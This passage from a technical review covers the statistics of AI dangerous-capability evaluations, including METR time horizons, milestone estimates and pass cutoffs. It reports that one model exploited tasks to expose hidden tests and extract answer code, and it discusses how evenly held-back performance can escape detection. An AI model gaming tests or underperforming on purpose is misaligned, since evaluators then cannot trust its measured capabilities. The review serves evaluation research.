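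These results do not show how maximum likelihood behaves on a short battery, because with almost 2,000 questions per subject there is practically no finite-sample bias. An estimate from ten random biology questions would have a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 2.3 logits, about 14 times that of the full set, while all twelve models lie within 3.6 logits of each other. Quite often, such a sample would give no finite estimate. Someone with access to the answers could measure each estimator's bias by drawing thousands of ten-question samples, but FUSE does not include such a test. Neither FUSE nor the other two studies compare maximum likelihood with a rule of thumb.

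The size of the bank is also somewhat misleading, because only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards. The rest test the science that someone would need to know first. On those 304, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook GPT-5.5 for first place, though the 1.3-point gap between them is smaller than its margin of error. A standard error of 0.1 logits therefore describes how precisely FUSE measures general knowledge of biology and chemistry, much more than how precisely it measures knowledge that would help an attacker.

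Blocked answers may cause a larger error than any of these. FUSE counts an empty reply as wrong. In a separate part of the study, three Claude models returned empty replies in 68 to 79 percent of turns in adversarial conversations, apparently because a filter outside the model removed the text. If the filter also blocked answers to some of the knowledge questions, it would have lowered these models' estimates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 1.14 logits below the older Opus 4.5 in biology but 1.22 logits above it in chemistry, which would be strange if both figures measured only knowledge. The paper does not examine whether filtering explains this pattern.

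### Wording and instructions

A model that fails a benchmark item might pass a paraphrase of it. Jo and Wilson measured this effect with seven small open models on eight tasks, such as picking the word that rhymes or judging whether an argument is valid. They gave each question in up to 20 alternative versions and compared the average result with the result for the original. The original wording raised or lowered measured accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on both the model and the task. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated one Llama model's accuracy and overstated a Qwen model's.

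A 15-point shift in accuracy is 0.6 logits if accuracy rises from 50 to 65 percent, and 1.1 logits if it rises from 10 to 25 percent. Either shift is several times the standard errors in FUSE. Shifts were generally smaller in two more capable but now dated models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. They reached about 8 points on a film recommendation task and somewhat more on hard science questions.

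Jo and Wilson argue that these effects don't cancel out over many items, because the same few people usually write all the questions in a similar style. Paraphrasing the questions is only a partial remedy, because as the number of paraphrases grows, the average result approaches the model's true pass rate plus any bias the paraphrases share. Paraphrases therefore reduce the bias only if they are closer than the original to how people would naturally ask the question. A test with ten tasks is short enough that a tester can write several versions of each and see whether the results change.

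Instructions can shift an estimate more than wording does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, this raised the estimated tendency to refuse by a median of 1.69 logits, and by up to 3.94. A person-fit statistic, set to flag 10 percent of ordinary models, flagged only 35 percent of these runs, because a model that is cautious on every item looks like an ordinary strict model. It flagged at least 90 percent of runs in which the caution applied to only some items.

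With 40 items, comparing a model's ability estimate with its earlier one detected 84 percent of the uniformly cautious runs. This comparison is not possible for a newly trained model, which has no earlier estimate. If such a model held back evenly across a dangerous-capability battery, the pattern of its answers would probably not reveal this, and detection would be even harder with a battery of ten items.

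### Models abler than the calibration sample

The model that matters most for a capability threshold is often the most capable one so far. Random splits do not test this case, because the held-out models come from the same population as the calibration models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the chosen items will stay informative for future models.

A short form can pass such a check and still underestimate a stronger model's ability. Suppose a tester picks the ten items that are most informative about past models, all equally hard, so that each past model has between a 20 and an 80 percent chance of passing each item. Weighted likelihood then has a bias of no more than about 0.01 logits for those models. But a new model with an ability four logits above the items' difficulty would get a perfect score in 83 percent of tests, and its estimated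 ability would average 2.84 logits above that difficulty, which is 1.16 logits too low.

An adaptive test would respond by moving to harder items, provided the bank has any. But the usual data cleaning removes the hardest ones. Both *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and ATLAS discard items with no variation between models, which includes items that no past model passed. This makes sense for comparing past models, since such items don't distinguish between them. A developer watching for a new capability should keep the items that every earlier model failed, because a pass on one would be informative even though the developer cannot estimate the item's difficulty from past results.

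Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on later models, which is closer to the real problem. They calibrated items from ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested the method on 322 models released afterwards. The mean absolute error in ability was 0.126 to 0.162, depending on when the test stopped, compared with 0.084 to 0.120 for a random split. In a second test, they left out a family of 321 models with a different architecture, and the error was about the same as for the random split.

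An increase in error of 30 to 50 percent is modest, but this test is less demanding than it seems. The later models were not necessarily abler, because developers keep releasing small models alongside large ones. If the full-benchmark reference used the same old item parameters as the short test, errors in those parameters would also partly cancel. Predictions of plain accuracy are not affected by this cancellation, and their error rose from about 3 percentage points to about 4.5. The paper does not report the direction of the errors, so the estimates for the new models might have been too low, too high, or some of each.

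A better test would hold out the most capable models instead of the newest, calibrate the items on the other models, and report the average signed error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they are releasing all their data, so this test should be possible for refusal and truthfulness.

Memorisation could cause an error in the opposite direction. If a new model's training data contained three items of a ten-item battery, a model with a 10 percent chance on each of the others would pass 3.7 items on average instead of one. The Rasch formula converts that pass rate to an ability of −0.53 instead of −2.20. Fixed short forms are especially vulnerable to this because every model gets the same few items. ATLAS spreads the risk by varying the items. On the five main benchmarks, any two models shared only 11 to 24 percent of their questions. FUSE uses public questions, and its researchers did not check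 whether the models had seen them in training.

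## Reanalyses of agent tests with few tasks

An agent test gives a language model tools and a goal, such as training a classifier or finding a flaw in a program, and lets it work through many steps. Each task needs a working environment and an automatic scorer, and usually several people attempt it first so that testers know how hard it is. The most closely studied set is METR's suite of 228 software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that professional engineers typically made about four attempts at each task.

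Testing a model on the suite also takes at least one to two weeks of work, with six runs per task and about a thousand runs in all, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates. In a discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of METR's original paper wrote that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR publishes the result of every run, so outside statisticians have re-estimated the same models' abilities by other methods.

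### Ten runs of one task

METR reports that on tasks taking a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, its true success rate across all tasks of this length is 50 percent. The table shows how precisely different test designs would estimate that rate. The table's figures are calculated from this example and are not published results.

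| Design | Total runs | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One task, ten runs | 10 | 42 |
| Ten tasks, one run each | 10 | 16 |
| Ten tasks, six runs each | 60 | 13 |
| Sixty tasks, one run each | 60 | 6 |

Ten runs of one task give about as much information about an agent's ability as 1.4 runs of different tasks, and a million runs would give as much as 1.5. In two out of three cases, the tester would see ten passes or ten failures. That result would describe the agent's performance on that task almost perfectly, but it would give an infinite ability estimate.

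Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. In 83 percent of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60 percent if every run were an independent draw from a success rate that depended only on the AI model and the task's length. They therefore fitted a statistical model in which runs of the same task are correlated, so that a task with many runs counts for little more than a task with a few.

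Repeated runs can, however, show whether failures come from bad luck or from tasks the model can't do. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task in the example, five attempts at each would solve 97 percent of them. With the real mixture of tasks, five attempts would solve only about 66 percent, because GPT-5 can't do a third of them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses agreement between runs of the same task to study whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. METR's success curves alone can't show this, because many mixtures of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

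For an estimate of general ability, though, a tester with money for sixty more runs should spend it on new tasks if any exist, but often none do. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and METR then had 14 tasks in that range. With the mixture above, 14 tasks give a standard error of 11 percentage points, whether each task is run six times or an unlimited number of times.

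### The time horizon as an ability estimate

METR reports ability as a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model would complete half the time. In a research note of March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) writes the chance of success on a task of length t as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

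where h is the time horizon. This is the two-parameter model with different names. The logarithm of the horizon is the latent ability, the logarithm of the human time is the item's difficulty, and β is the discrimination, except that β belongs to the AI model here and not to the item. METR chooses h and β for each model by maximum likelihood, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

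The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success and about 70 minutes at 80 percent, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that slope, one logit of ability corresponds to a factor of 5.3 in task length, so errors that look moderate in logits are very large in hours.

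Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range in task length is wide by everyday standards, but it spans only about 1.5 logits. If the model passed half of ten equally hard items, the interval would be wider, at about 2.5 logits, or a 60-fold range in task length at the same slope.

### The few tasks at the top of the scale

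The upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Its few failures on the hardest tasks provide little evidence against a very high ability.

METR (2026) tried to ease this problem in January by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and estimated the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

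METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that isn't evidence of a better measurement. METR builds its intervals by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and attempts from the suite it has, and redrawing can't show how a model would do on 40-hour tasks that nobody has written. If the mixture in the GPT-5 example also held for the five longest tasks, the share solved, estimated from six runs of each, would have a standard error of 19 percentage points.

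### Which modelling choices moved the estimates

Until March 3, 2026, METR mistakenly fitted its curves by maximising the likelihood minus a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

A shallow curve overstates a strong model's time horizon. Suppose the data fix a model's success rate at 80 percent on one-hour tasks. Lowering the slope β from 0.6 to 0.55 then raises its 50 percent horizon from 10.1 hours to 12.4. For a weak model that passes 20 percent of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 6.0 minutes to 4.8.

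In Bayesian terms, the penalty was a prior favouring a slope of zero. It pushed ability estimates outwards, whereas a prior on ability pulls them towards the prior's centre. Anyone who adds a penalty to stabilise a short test should check which parameter it acts on.

METR then tries other defensible choices in its note. Except in the first row, the changes below are relative to the corrected fit. They mostly concern the newest models.

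| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | down by up to 20% | generally up |
| Other shapes for the success curve | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | down by 10–15% | little change |
| Correcting for noise in human times | down by about 30%, possibly 0–60% | up by about 20%, possibly 0–50% |
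| Leaving out public tasks | usually little change, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | down for most recent models |

Most of these suggest that recent 50 percent horizons are too high. Lord's formula also gives an upward bias for maximum likelihood estimates when a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of most items. However, the causes METR examines are different, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove all of them.

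Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon because they change the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks would predict almost certain success on tasks of a few minutes, yet models occasionally fail those. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so fitting produces a shallower curve and a longer horizon. METR showed the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, which lowered its 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9. An ability estimate that falls when results improve is hard to defend, and a tester with a small suite could run the same check in minutes.

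METR also fitted one slope shared by all models, which predicted results on held-out task families better than any alternative it tried. This suggests that fitting a separate slope for each model adds more error from noise than it removes by being more realistic. Discriminations estimated from small samples of models on safety benchmarks probably had the same problem.

No published study appears to compare maximum likelihood with the highest-level-passed rule on a real, short dangerous-capability battery. METR's note perhaps comes closest, since it compares the maximum likelihood curve with cruder methods, such as a rolling average of success rates over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80 percent horizons by a factor of 2. At a slope of 0.6, a factor of 1.5 is only a quarter of a logit. The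 choice of method therefore matters less than the choice of tasks, as METR concludes. But METR's suite has 228 tasks, and the methods would probably disagree more on a suite of ten.

The row on public tasks shows that a few tasks can change an estimate substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the public tasks are removed, and nearly all of the drop comes from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 did well because it is good at optimisation problems, not because it was trained on published solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

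### Errors in the human times

Item difficulty is measured by how long a task takes humans, and this measure is noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks recorded as longest probably have times that are too high by chance, so a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit.

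To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the recorded times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that figure, because adding as much noise as the data contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Zhao raises another objection, worked out for a related estimate from the same runs. Backward extrapolation is sound if the recorded times scatter around the true ones, but it corrects too much if the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as might happen when a researcher gives a whole group of tasks the same typical value.

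Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, they would be an imperfect measure of task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI models to fit a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, where METR had used a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their fits predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version of METR's method on all twelve of their measures, mainly because they improved predictions for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

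They also plotted the Rasch abilities of the same AI models, rescaled to fit METR's chart, and these almost coincided with METR's estimates. This agreement supports using METR's estimates as a measure of ability, but gives less support for taking the hours literally. The line may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours.

The 80 percent horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The success curve for a task of typical difficulty is therefore steeper than the average curve over all tasks. Zhao cites a reanalysis by Jonas Moss in which the choice of curve changes the 80 percent horizon by about a factor of ten. Anyone setting a threshold that requires reliable success would have to specify which curve it uses.

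Changing the tasks also changed the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old suite and the enlarged one. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95 percent interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A tenfold difference between two models on the old suite would become about a 16-fold difference on the new one. Costa calculates that a comparison this small would reliably detect only departures of about 25 percent from a ratio of 1. Still, a threshold set in hours on one version of a suite may not represent the same level of ability on the next.

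### When the model cheats

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). No choice of curve could solve this problem. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

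| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. At the slope implied for Opus 4.6, this ratio corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 logits, which is larger than most of the statistical biases discussed so far.

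METR's normal practice is to count cheating as failure. This may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly had the shortcut been unavailable. Counting cheating as success overstates the ability to do the task as set, though an exploit that defeats the test's defences is evidence of a different skill that is also worrying. Leaving out the cheating runs also biases the estimate, for much the same reason that dropping zero scores does. It removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

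METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That seems reasonable, though it means the suite built to measure this capability contributed little to the judgement.

### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. The new suite has tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on The Information, reports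 that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale. But people rarely attempt a week-long task just to time it, so estimated times probably matter more than before. Some of the new tasks test judgement instead of checkable work. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such a result is difficult to place on a scale of hours, because it doesn't show how much better a model would have to be to succeed.

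### Splitting a task into milestones

A tester who can't afford more tasks can try to get more information out of each one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind split dangerous tasks into milestones that an agent had to pass in order. They started the agent at each milestone from a prepared state, as if it had completed the earlier ones, ran it several times there, and multiplied the success rates. For k milestones the estimate is

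P(whole task) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a task has two milestones, each with a true success rate of 1 in 20, the whole task succeeds on average once in 400 runs. A tester who makes 100 complete runs has a 78 percent chance of seeing no success. Testing each milestone 100 times and multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate with almost ten times less variance. This takes roughly the same amount of testing, since each run covers only part of the task. The estimate is also unbiased, provided that the rates measured from prepared states match those in complete runs and that there is no other way through the task.

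Even then, with ten runs per milestone instead of 100, at least one of the two milestones would have no successes in 84 percent of tests, which would make the product zero. The average over many tests is still correct only because the other tests give estimates that are much too high.

Højmark and colleagues (2024) checked the method's estimates against success rates measured directly, which is possible when tasks are inexpensive enough to run many times. They built ten tasks from smaller steps involving a terminal, Python programs, logic and mathematics. They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o and in some easier cases with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

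The method worked when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the right order. The true success rate then lay inside the method's 97.5 percent interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer had to be correct, which is what matters for a real threat, the true rate lay outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the method clearly understated success.

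This happened because agents found other ways to reach the answer. They could do steps in a different order, skip one, or use a method nobody had foreseen. In one task, the designers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In another, a step had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed the preceding step could still guess. Guessing has the largest effect on hard steps. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of solving a step properly and otherwise guesses among 12 answers, it passes the step 12.9 percent of the time, and a milestone estimate based on proper solutions is too low by a factor of 2.6.

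Prepared states can instead make the estimate too high. On one task with a true success rate of 1 percent, starting the second milestone from a human-written solution to the first gave an overall estimate of 4.3 percent. Even when the agent passed the first milestone, its work was poor, so the human solution gave it a better start than it would normally have had.

This test used old models and ten tasks made specifically for it, so the size of the error is weak evidence about systems in 2026. But the cause of the error remains. More capable agents can probably complete a task in more ways, so a fixed list of milestones would miss more of their successes.

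### Forty failed runs

One of the original tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Maximum likelihood would put the chance of completing the task at zero. Phuong and colleagues instead gave every milestone a uniform prior, which treats all success rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand. They reported a 97.5 percent probability that the chance of completing one full trial was below 1 in 2,700.

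Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what could be concluded from the same forty failures without a prior. They wanted a procedure that would wrongly declare the agent safe at most 2.5 percent of the time, whatever its true success rates. The Bayesian bound does not guarantee this, because it averages over possible rates, weighted by the prior.

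Their reasoning starts from the most dangerous set of success rates that could still produce forty failures with a probability of 2.5 percent. For a full trial without interruptions, that is the case in which all four milestones have the same rate p, where

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.088

The chance of passing all four is then p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. For a single trial, this guarantee is about six times tighter than the published bound, presumably because the uniform prior gives so much weight to high success rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do not make this comparison, and they note that the two kinds of bound mean different things.

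But an attacker, or an agent acting on its own, can usually try again after failing. The paper calculates how many tries the forty failures would allow before the chance of completing the task could exceed 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 166 complete trials. Measured in attempts at individual milestones, that limit is 169 by a simple formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent instead keeps the milestones it has passed and repeats only the one it failed, the limit is 10 attempts.

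The gap is so large because an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, not four in a row. By direct calculation, at p = 0.088 it would finish within 10 attempts 0.8 percent of the time and within 40 attempts about 47 percent of the time. So an agent that passes a full trial once in 16,600 tries could have almost an even chance of finishing the task in 40 attempts, the number the testers made. Many real tasks let an agent save its work, such as a stolen password or a working piece of code.

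More failed runs would help, but the number needed also depends strongly on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. To show that a million attempts at a four-milestone task carry a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the paper's best rule requires about 1,200 failures if every failure erases that progress, and about 16 million if none does.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the agent succeeds at least as often from prepared states as it would in use, whatever its history of earlier attempts. They also depend on the assumption that it can't skip a milestone or find another route. The test results can't confirm these assumptions, and the experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives reason to doubt them. The outcomes of different attempts may also depend on a shared hidden cause. Suppose that in 10 percent of campaigns the agent finds an approach that works at every milestone,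 and in the rest it fails throughout. Across fresh campaigns, the success rate at each of two milestones would be 10 percent. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 percent chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 10 percent.

Zhao looked for a related effect in METR's data by testing whether runs launched at about the same time succeed or fail together more often than runs launched at different times. Across all models, Zhao found no sign of this. But the test would have detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 only 5 to 13 percent of the time, so the result leaves the question open.

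## What estimation error does to threshold decisions

A developer that compares a test result with a capability threshold can err by clearing a model above the threshold (a miss) or flagging one below it (a false alarm). Suppose a test has ten equally hard items, the threshold is an even chance of passing each one, and the developer flags any model that passes five or more. A model with a 60 percent chance of passing each item is above the threshold, but the developer will clear it 17 percent of the time because it passed four or fewer.

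The table shows what other cutoffs would do. The figures here and in the other worked examples are direct calculations, not published results.

| Flag a model from | Miss: model at 60% | False alarm: model at 40% | False alarm: model at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.2% | 95% | 62% |
| 3 passes | 1.2% | 83% | 32% |
| 4 passes | 5.5% | 62% | 12% |
| 5 passes | 17% | 37% | 3% |
| 6 passes | 37% | 17% | 0.6% |

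A ten-item test distinguishes a model with a true success rate of 60 percent from one at 20 percent fairly well, but not from one at 40 percent. Adding items reduces both missed detections and false alarms, whereas moving the cutoff reduces one but increases the other. With 40 items and a cutoff of 20 correct answers, the test would miss the 60 percent model about 7 percent of the time and falsely flag the 40 percent model about 13 percent of the time.

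A safety margin is a lower cutoff expressed in logits. To miss at most 5 percent of models exactly at the threshold, the developer would have to flag every model that passes two or more items. The maximum likelihood estimate for two passes is −1.39, so the margin is about 1.4 logits. With a hundred items, a margin of 0.3 logits would be enough.

### What a miss costs

Missing a dangerous model usually costs more than delaying a harmless one, which is a reason to flag models below the threshold too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, sets out the standard rule for choosing the cutoff. Let L be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and O the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Let Λ be the chance that a dangerous model would produce the observed result, divided by the chance that a safe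 one would. The developer should clear the model only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O)

Suppose dangerous models pass 60 percent of items, safe ones pass 20 percent, and both are equally likely beforehand. Each pass multiplies Λ, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe, by 3, and each fail halves it. On a ten-item test, if missing a dangerous model is as bad as flagging a safe one, the developer should flag any model that passes at least four items. The threshold drops to three if a miss is ten times as bad, and to two if it is a hundred times as bad.

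The cutoff has to fall further when dangerous and safe models are closer in ability. Before rounding, it falls by ln(L) divided by the gap in ability, where L is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The gap is 1.79 logits in this example, but only 0.81 if safe models pass 40 percent of the items. With the smaller gap and a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is three passes, but it lowers the expected loss by only 4 percent compared with flagging every model without testing. If a miss is more than 58 times as bad, the developer should flag even a model that passes nothing, so the test no longer affects the decision.

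The odds O matter as much as L, the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If only one model in eleven is dangerous, O is 1/10, which cancels an L of 10. A developer that feels confident about its new model could therefore justify a lenient cutoff by assuming a low O, without any new evidence. Gekker and colleagues recommend that experts set capability thresholds while they design a test, before the results are in. L and O should probably be set then too.

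### When the choice of estimator changes nothing

Much of the bias in ability estimates has no effect on decisions if the developer always uses the same battery. Under the Rasch model, the ratio Λ for a dangerous model of ability θ₁ and a safe one of ability θ₀ is

Λ = C × e^(K(θ₁ − θ₀))

where K is the number of passes and C depends on the items and the two abilities but not on the results. Λ rises with K and depends on nothing else in the results, so a cutoff on Λ is a cutoff on the number of passes. By a classic result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate misses the dangerous model less often. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this result for trials with two outcomes, and notes that a single count is no longer enough when each trial yields a richer report.

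With any estimator that rises with the number of passes, such as maximum likelihood, weighted likelihood or the posterior mode, the developer can flag exactly the models that pass five or more items by placing its cutoff between the estimates for four and five passes. All three estimators then give the same decisions, however biased they are. The same holds under the two-parameter model if the developer weights each pass by the item's discrimination and all the estimators use the same discriminations.

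The equivalence fails if the developer sets the threshold as a fixed ability value and doesn't adjust it for the estimator. For example, the developer might set the threshold at +2 logits and use ten items of difficulty 0.

| Estimator | Passes needed to reach +2 | Miss: ability +3 | False alarm: ability +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 9 | 8% | 20% |
| Weighted likelihood | 10 | 38% | 4% |
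| Posterior mode, standard normal prior | impossible | 100% | 0% |

Even a perfect score gives a posterior mode of only +1.63, so this developer would clear every model it tested. If it set each estimator's cutoff at the estimate for nine passes (2.20, 1.85 and 1.24 logits), the other two rows would match the first.

Bias also matters again when a developer changes the battery. Suppose a developer flags models that pass at least five of ten items of difficulty 0, which corresponds to an ability of 0, and then switches to ten items of difficulty +2 because the old ones have become too easy. A model of ability 0 passes only 12 percent of the new items, so the developer needs a new cutoff. Maximum likelihood puts it at two passes and weighted likelihood puts it at one. For a model of ability +1, the miss rate is 20 percent with the two-pass cutoff and 4 percent with the one-pass cutoff. For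 a model of ability −1, the false-alarm rate is 8 percent with the two-pass cutoff and 38 percent with the one-pass cutoff. Neither cutoff is clearly wrong, but a developer may choose between them without noticing when it picks its software.

Changing the cutoff can't make the highest-level-passed rule equivalent to a count of passes, because the rule ignores most of the results. Suppose a test has seven items with difficulties from −3 to +3, a dangerous model has ability +1, and a safe one has ability −1. Flagging any model that passes at least four items gives 15 percent misses and 15 percent false alarms. Flagging any model whose highest pass is at difficulty +1 or above gives 32 percent misses and 18 percent false alarms. These figures assume the Rasch model, and the highest-level rule would do better than the count if models never passed items above their level.

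### Concluding that a capability is absent

Developers often want to conclude that a model lacks a capability because it failed every item. The 95 percent upper bound on its pass rate is the rate at which such a clean run of failures would still happen 5 percent of the time. For ten independent trials,

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.26

A model that fails all ten items could still have a 26 percent chance of passing a similar item. Under the Rasch model, that chance corresponds to an ability 1.05 logits below the items' difficulty. This gives the developer a finite upper bound on ability, whereas the maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity.

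Ruling out a pass rate of 5 percent takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299. If the model passes once, ruling out 5 percent takes 93 trials instead of 59. Safe models can also miss this requirement. A model with a true pass rate of 1 percent would fail all 59 trials in only 55 percent of tests, so the developer would often be unable to clear it.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a claim of absence as a hypothesis test. The tester names a pass rate p₀ that would be unsafe and checks whether the number of passes in n independent trials justifies concluding that the true rate is lower. The paper derives exact tests and power curves, which give the chance that a test of a given length will reach that conclusion when it is true. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that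 several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

They also propose a sequential test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average. For example, suppose the tester wants to distinguish a dangerous rate of 5 percent from a safe one of 1 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of either mistake. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each failure and by 0.01/0.05 after each pass. The tester stops and concludes that the capability is absent if the ratio reaches 19, or that it is dangerous if the ratio falls to 1/19.

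A model that never passes would clear this test after 72 attempts, and one early pass would add 39 more. A model with a true pass rate of 1 percent would need about 107 attempts on average, by the usual approximation. A fixed-length test with the same guarantees needs 181, so the saving is close to the maximum that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report. The tester has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because stopping a fixed-length test at a convenient moment makes mistakes more frequent.

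Testing several capabilities requires even more trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adjust for this with standard corrections. The simplest divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities and an overall error rate of 5 percent, each claim may be wrong only 1 percent of the time, so ruling out a 5 percent pass rate takes 90 failures in a row instead of 59.

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. Sixty failures, from six runs on each of ten tasks, appear to exclude a 5 percent success rate. But if runs of the same task have a correlation of about two thirds, as in the GPT-5 example, the 60 runs provide about as much information as 14 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 19 percent. Kaur calls this adjustment a first approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself for more exact results. Kaur also reviewed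 nine public safety disclosures by developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

How reassuring a run of failures is depends on what "dangerous" means. If dangerous models pass 60 percent of items and safe ones pass 20 percent, ten failures reduce the odds of danger by a factor of about 1,000. If the rates are 5 and 2.5 percent, ten failures reduce the odds by less than a quarter. By Kaur's calculation, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers missing a dangerous model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one would need 915 failures to choose between rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, and over 92,000 if both rates were a hundred times lower.

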